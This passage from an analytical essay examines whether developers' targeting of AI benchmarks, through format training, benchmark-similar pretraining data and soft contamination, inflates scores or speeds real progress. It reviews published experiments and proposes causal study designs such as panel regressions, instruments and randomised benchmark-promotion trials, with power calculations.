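On MMLU, most of the newer models' lead seems to have been skill at multiple-choice questions. When the researchers stopped listing the options and instead checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability as a continuation, the lead fell from 6.8 points to 0.8. Newer models had no significant lead on two other tests, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, in their usual format, but led by 12.0 and 11.4 points once the researchers rewrote these as multiple-choice tests. If MMLU is supposed to measure knowledge, this part of the gain is score inflation. The same explanation doesn't work for GSM8K, which has no answer options, and the extra problems may have taught the models some real mathematics.

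The lead's disappearance doesn't prove that developers of newer models had trained them on the test task. Newer models may also have been trained on better mathematical data in general, and training on 600,000 extra problems could make that advantage redundant. The researchers chose November 2023 because technical reports began to mention relevant practices around then, but they did not observe how much each developer had used those practices.

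They also varied the dose, meaning the number of task examples used for extra training. Without any, the older models needed about 1.3 × 10²² computing operations in training before they did better than guessing on MMLU. That threshold fell to 5.6 × 10²¹ after 6,400 examples and to 5.6 × 10²⁰, a 23rd of the original, after 64,000. So a small dose can make a score rise with much less training compute, even if much of the rise comes from familiarity with the format.

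An evaluator could apply the same correction to other tests, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues warn that suitable data may be expensive or unavailable. Outsiders may be unable to match a developer's preparation if it used proprietary data.

### How far the gains spread

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) targeted benchmarks much earlier in training. Its method compares web text with examples from the chosen benchmarks' training sets and keeps the most similar tenth. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on different selections and tested them on ten standard benchmarks, including MMLU, and on 39 others.

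| Text the model learned from | Average on the ten (%) | Average on the 39 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by an existing quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Most similar to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Most similar to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Targeting the ten benchmarks raised their average by 1.7 points over the existing filter and lowered the average on the 39 others by 2.1 points. This negative spillover arises here because the amount of text is fixed, so text for one purpose displaces text for another. An analyst who subtracted the second change from the first would estimate the effect of targeting at 3.8 points, more than twice the true gain.

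Targeting the 39 varied benchmarks did not lower scores on the ten. In smaller runs, scores on the ten barely changed as the number of targeted benchmarks rose from one to five, then climbed steadily as the researchers added more. If Lambert is right that a laboratory works on about 50 tests at once, its targeting may be closer to this broad kind, which would spread the effect over many abilities instead of concentrating it on the benchmarks in its launch table.

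The same effort also helped some benchmarks far more than others. Compared with unfiltered text, targeting all ten benchmarks cut the compute needed to reach a given score by about 90% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, but by only 44% on WinoGrande. Comparing doses requires an assumption called strong parallel trends, which would fail if developers preferred to target benchmarks like ARC-Easy.

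Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, tested transfer more directly. They rewrote half of a benchmark's questions, changing the wording but not the underlying problem, and trained the open model Olmo 3 on the rewritten versions. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a related benchmark. The table gives one kind of rewriting for each test.

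| Benchmark | Score before (%) | Half used for training (%) | Unseen half (%) | Related benchmark (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 to 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 to 49.3 |
| MBPP (short programming tasks) | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 to 67.0 |

The MuSR result shows a weakness in using fresh questions to separate ability from score inflation. The model gained 20 points on questions it had never seen, so anyone testing it with new items of the same type would have counted the whole gain as ability. Its score on the related test, a set of detective puzzles, hardly changed. But that test was a poor check, because Olmo 3 scored only a few points above guessing and might have done so even if its reasoning had improved. Gains did carry over between programming tests, where training on versions of MBPP raised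 the HumanEval score by almost 12 points.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tried a more realistic dose, based on how often they had found such near-copies in Olmo 3's training data. They replaced 500 of 10,000 training examples with rewritten MuSR questions. Three models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse.

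*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) reports an experiment close to one that a laboratory could run on itself. Two training runs differed only in how the researchers sampled 10 billion tokens (word fragments) from the same pool of 15 billion. The sample that favoured material on the model's known weaknesses produced modest gains, mainly on mathematics tests, and left general scores almost unchanged. The pool was so small that the two samples probably shared much of their text, so the difference in dose may also have been small.

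### From one model to the whole field

These experiments show what a dose can do to a model, but the researchers chose the doses. Even the realistic dose in the MuSR experiment reflects accidental copies in one open dataset, not a developer's effort to raise a score. Most of the models were also small by current standards, and larger models can respond differently. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, small models did best with the 3% of text most similar to the benchmarks, while much larger models did best with the top 30%.

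The experiments also measure a one-time gain, while b in the regression measures extra progress per year. The existing filter needed 2.1 times as much compute as the web-text method to reach the same scores on the ten benchmarks. If developers doubled their training compute every six months, that saving would let them reach a given score about six and a half months sooner. Progress would then continue at the old rate unless developers kept finding improvements. The comparison probably understates the effect of targeting, because the existing filter was also chosen by testing candidates on benchmarks.

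An experiment on one model also can't show whether targeting a benchmark speeds up the field. Other developers might have reached the same score just as soon without the benchmark, or they might have copied the method and applied it elsewhere.

A simulation can include these other developers. Dave and colleagues used theirs, which also has 51 groups of customers, to compare public with private benchmarks. With language models playing the developers, making every benchmark private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. But in a version with rule-based developers, at least 93% of the change came from how the researchers had weighted different abilities in the private tests, and hardly any came from developers changing what they worked on. Such a simulation can't estimate how much targeting speeds real progress, because its creators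 decide how strongly abilities respond to investment. An analyst could still use one to test a planned regression, by building in a known effect, generating artificial data and checking whether the regression recovers the effect.

### Following each benchmark as its dose changes

A panel design follows the same benchmarks over several years and asks whether each one progresses faster in years when developers target it more. The regression becomes

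g = aᵢ + yₜ + bT + e

where aᵢ is a separate constant for each benchmark and yₜ is one for each year. The benchmark constants absorb everything about a benchmark that stays the same, such as whether a computer can check the answers. The year constants absorb general progress.

Suppose a programming test progresses by 0.80 in the first year and 1.10 in the second, while its dose rises from 1 to 2. A bird-recognition test progresses by 0.40 and then 0.50, while its dose stays at 1. Comparing the two tests in the second year alone gives an effect of 0.60, most of which reflects lasting differences between programming and bird recognition. The panel estimate is 0.20, the difference between the programming test's change of 0.30 and the bird test's change of 0.10.

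This removes common causes only if they are constant over time. If programming became more valuable to customers in the second year, developers would have had a reason to raise both the dose and their general investment in programming. It also does not remove the reverse causality in the two-way model.

Like other controls, the benchmark constants also make noise in the proxy more damaging. Suppose that lasting differences between benchmarks account for 60% of the variance in the true dose, and that the noise is independent from year to year. With the earlier proxy, which had a reliability of 0.5, the panel estimate would be 0.06 when the true effect is 0.20.

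Developers mostly highlight recent benchmarks, so there is also little time to observe a benchmark before targeting begins. Running older models on a benchmark after its release can help by showing how fast scores were rising before any developer could have targeted it. A panel would also need the same outside tester to keep scoring new models after developers lose interest in the benchmark.

### Prizes and withdrawals

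A sudden change in attention is more informative than gradual drift, provided its timing is unrelated to progress. For example, if a sponsor announces a large prize for one of two similar tests, an analyst can compare how much progress speeds up on each. If both had been progressing by 0.50 a year, and the rates afterwards are 0.80 with the prize and 0.60 without, the estimated effect of the prize is 0.20 a year.

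Sponsors probably don't choose tests at random, though. They may prefer one where progress seems to have stalled, and an unusually slow year tends to be followed by a more normal one. If the correlation between one year's progress and the next is 0.6, a test whose progress was 0.20 below average last year will be only 0.12 below average this year, so it speeds up by 0.08 even without a prize. A sponsor who instead picks a test that seems close to a breakthrough creates a larger false effect.

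A prize also attracts more entries, so the analyst should retest the winners on new questions to remove the effect of luck. Even a real effect may be weak evidence about the leading laboratories if it came mostly from small teams, since a sum that could support a small team for a year would hardly change a large company's plans.

A large developer's withdrawal from a benchmark is a similar event in reverse, but OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified partly because scores had almost stopped rising. Slow progress afterwards could just mean that the test had little room left. A popular test that disappeared because of a licensing dispute, while models still scored well below the maximum, would be a cleaner case. An analyst would need access to the questions to keep testing new models, and should expect any effect to take perhaps a year to appear, since models already in training would still benefit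 from earlier work. Developers might also keep training on similar tasks, which could leave the dose unchanged.

### An instrument for attention

An instrument is something that changes the dose and affects progress only through that change. The analyst divides the instrument's effect on progress by its effect on the dose, so the estimate uses only the variation in dose that the instrument caused.

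One candidate is a benchmark's release week. Benchmarks released in the same week as a major new model may get less attention, and benchmark creators usually can't predict such launches. Suppose benchmarks from quiet weeks receive an average dose of 1.0 and progress by 0.54 a year, while those from busy weeks receive 0.8 and progress by 0.50. Dividing the difference in progress by the difference in dose gives an estimate of 0.04/0.2, or 0.20 a year per unit of dose.

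This instrument would probably fail because a missed week of publicity has little effect on what a laboratory decides to train on months later. Even with the example's optimistic difference of 0.2 units, detecting a gap of 0.04 in progress would take about 2,450 benchmarks in each group if progress has a standard deviation of 0.5. The two groups together would need more benchmarks than Ott and colleagues collected.

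A weak instrument also magnifies small errors. Benchmark creators with contacts at a laboratory may know about a launch and avoid that week, and they may build tests of abilities that the laboratory is already improving. If this added 0.02 a year to progress in the quiet-week group, the estimate would rise from 0.20 to 0.30.

### Promoting benchmarks at random

An organiser could create a much stronger instrument by randomising which benchmarks it promotes. It could collect 40 finished benchmarks, publish them all on the same day and randomly pick 20 to promote with leaderboards, prizes and ready-made training tasks for developers. An outside tester would then score every major new model on all 40. The random choice doesn't depend on progress or commercial value, so without the promotion, scores in the two groups would have risen equally fast on average.

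But 40 benchmarks are too few to detect a modest effect. The smallest difference that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

where σ is the standard deviation of yearly progress across benchmarks and n is the number in each group. With 20 in each, this comes to about 0.9 standard deviations. If σ is 0.5, as in the earlier examples, promotion would have to add 0.45 a year, almost doubling an untargeted rate of 0.50.

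| True difference in yearly progress | In standard deviations | Chance of detection with 20 per group | Benchmarks per group for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.9 | about 80% | about 20 |
| 0.20 | 0.4 | 23% | about 100 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 9% | about 390 |

The middle row applies if promotion added one unit of dose with an effect of 0.20. Spillover would make the effect even harder to detect. If half of that gain also reached the unpromoted benchmarks, the difference between the two groups would shrink to 0.10, even though promotion had sped up progress on all 40 benchmarks. The difference would also be 0.10 without spillover if promotion added only half a unit of dose because many developers ignored it. A trial that found no difference would still be compatible with an effect of up to about 0.32 a year.

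The organiser could limit spillover by choosing at random which abilities to promote, instead of which single benchmarks, so that either all the programming tests are promoted or none are. This would make the experiment much less precise. With ten abilities of four benchmarks each, and a correlation of 0.5 between rates of progress on tests of the same ability, the smallest detectable difference rises from 0.9 to about 1.6 standard deviations.

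Scoring older models on all 40 benchmarks before publication would let the trial detect smaller differences. If earlier progress has a correlation of 0.6 with later progress, adjusting for it cuts the unexplained standard deviation by a fifth and the smallest detectable difference from 0.45 to about 0.36 a year. Larger gains in precision would require more benchmarks. If five organisers each ran the same trial with 40 benchmarks and pooled their results, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 a year.

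Promoting a benchmark could raise scores on it, and on fresh questions of the same type, without improving anything else, as may have happened with MuSR. For each benchmark, the tester should therefore keep a second, unpublished test of the same ability, built differently. Developers' tables and citations would show whether promotion had raised attention to the benchmark. To learn whether it had also raised the dose, the organiser would have to ask developers what they had worked on.

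To measure the effect of publication itself, researchers could randomise publication instead, releasing half of the benchmarks now and the rest two years later. The outside tester would score models on both halves in the meantime. This design needs the same numbers and has the same spillover problem. In either kind of trial, researchers could not responsibly promote or release a test that would help people build weapons, so they would have to measure harmless abilities, and developers may have different reasons for raising those scores.
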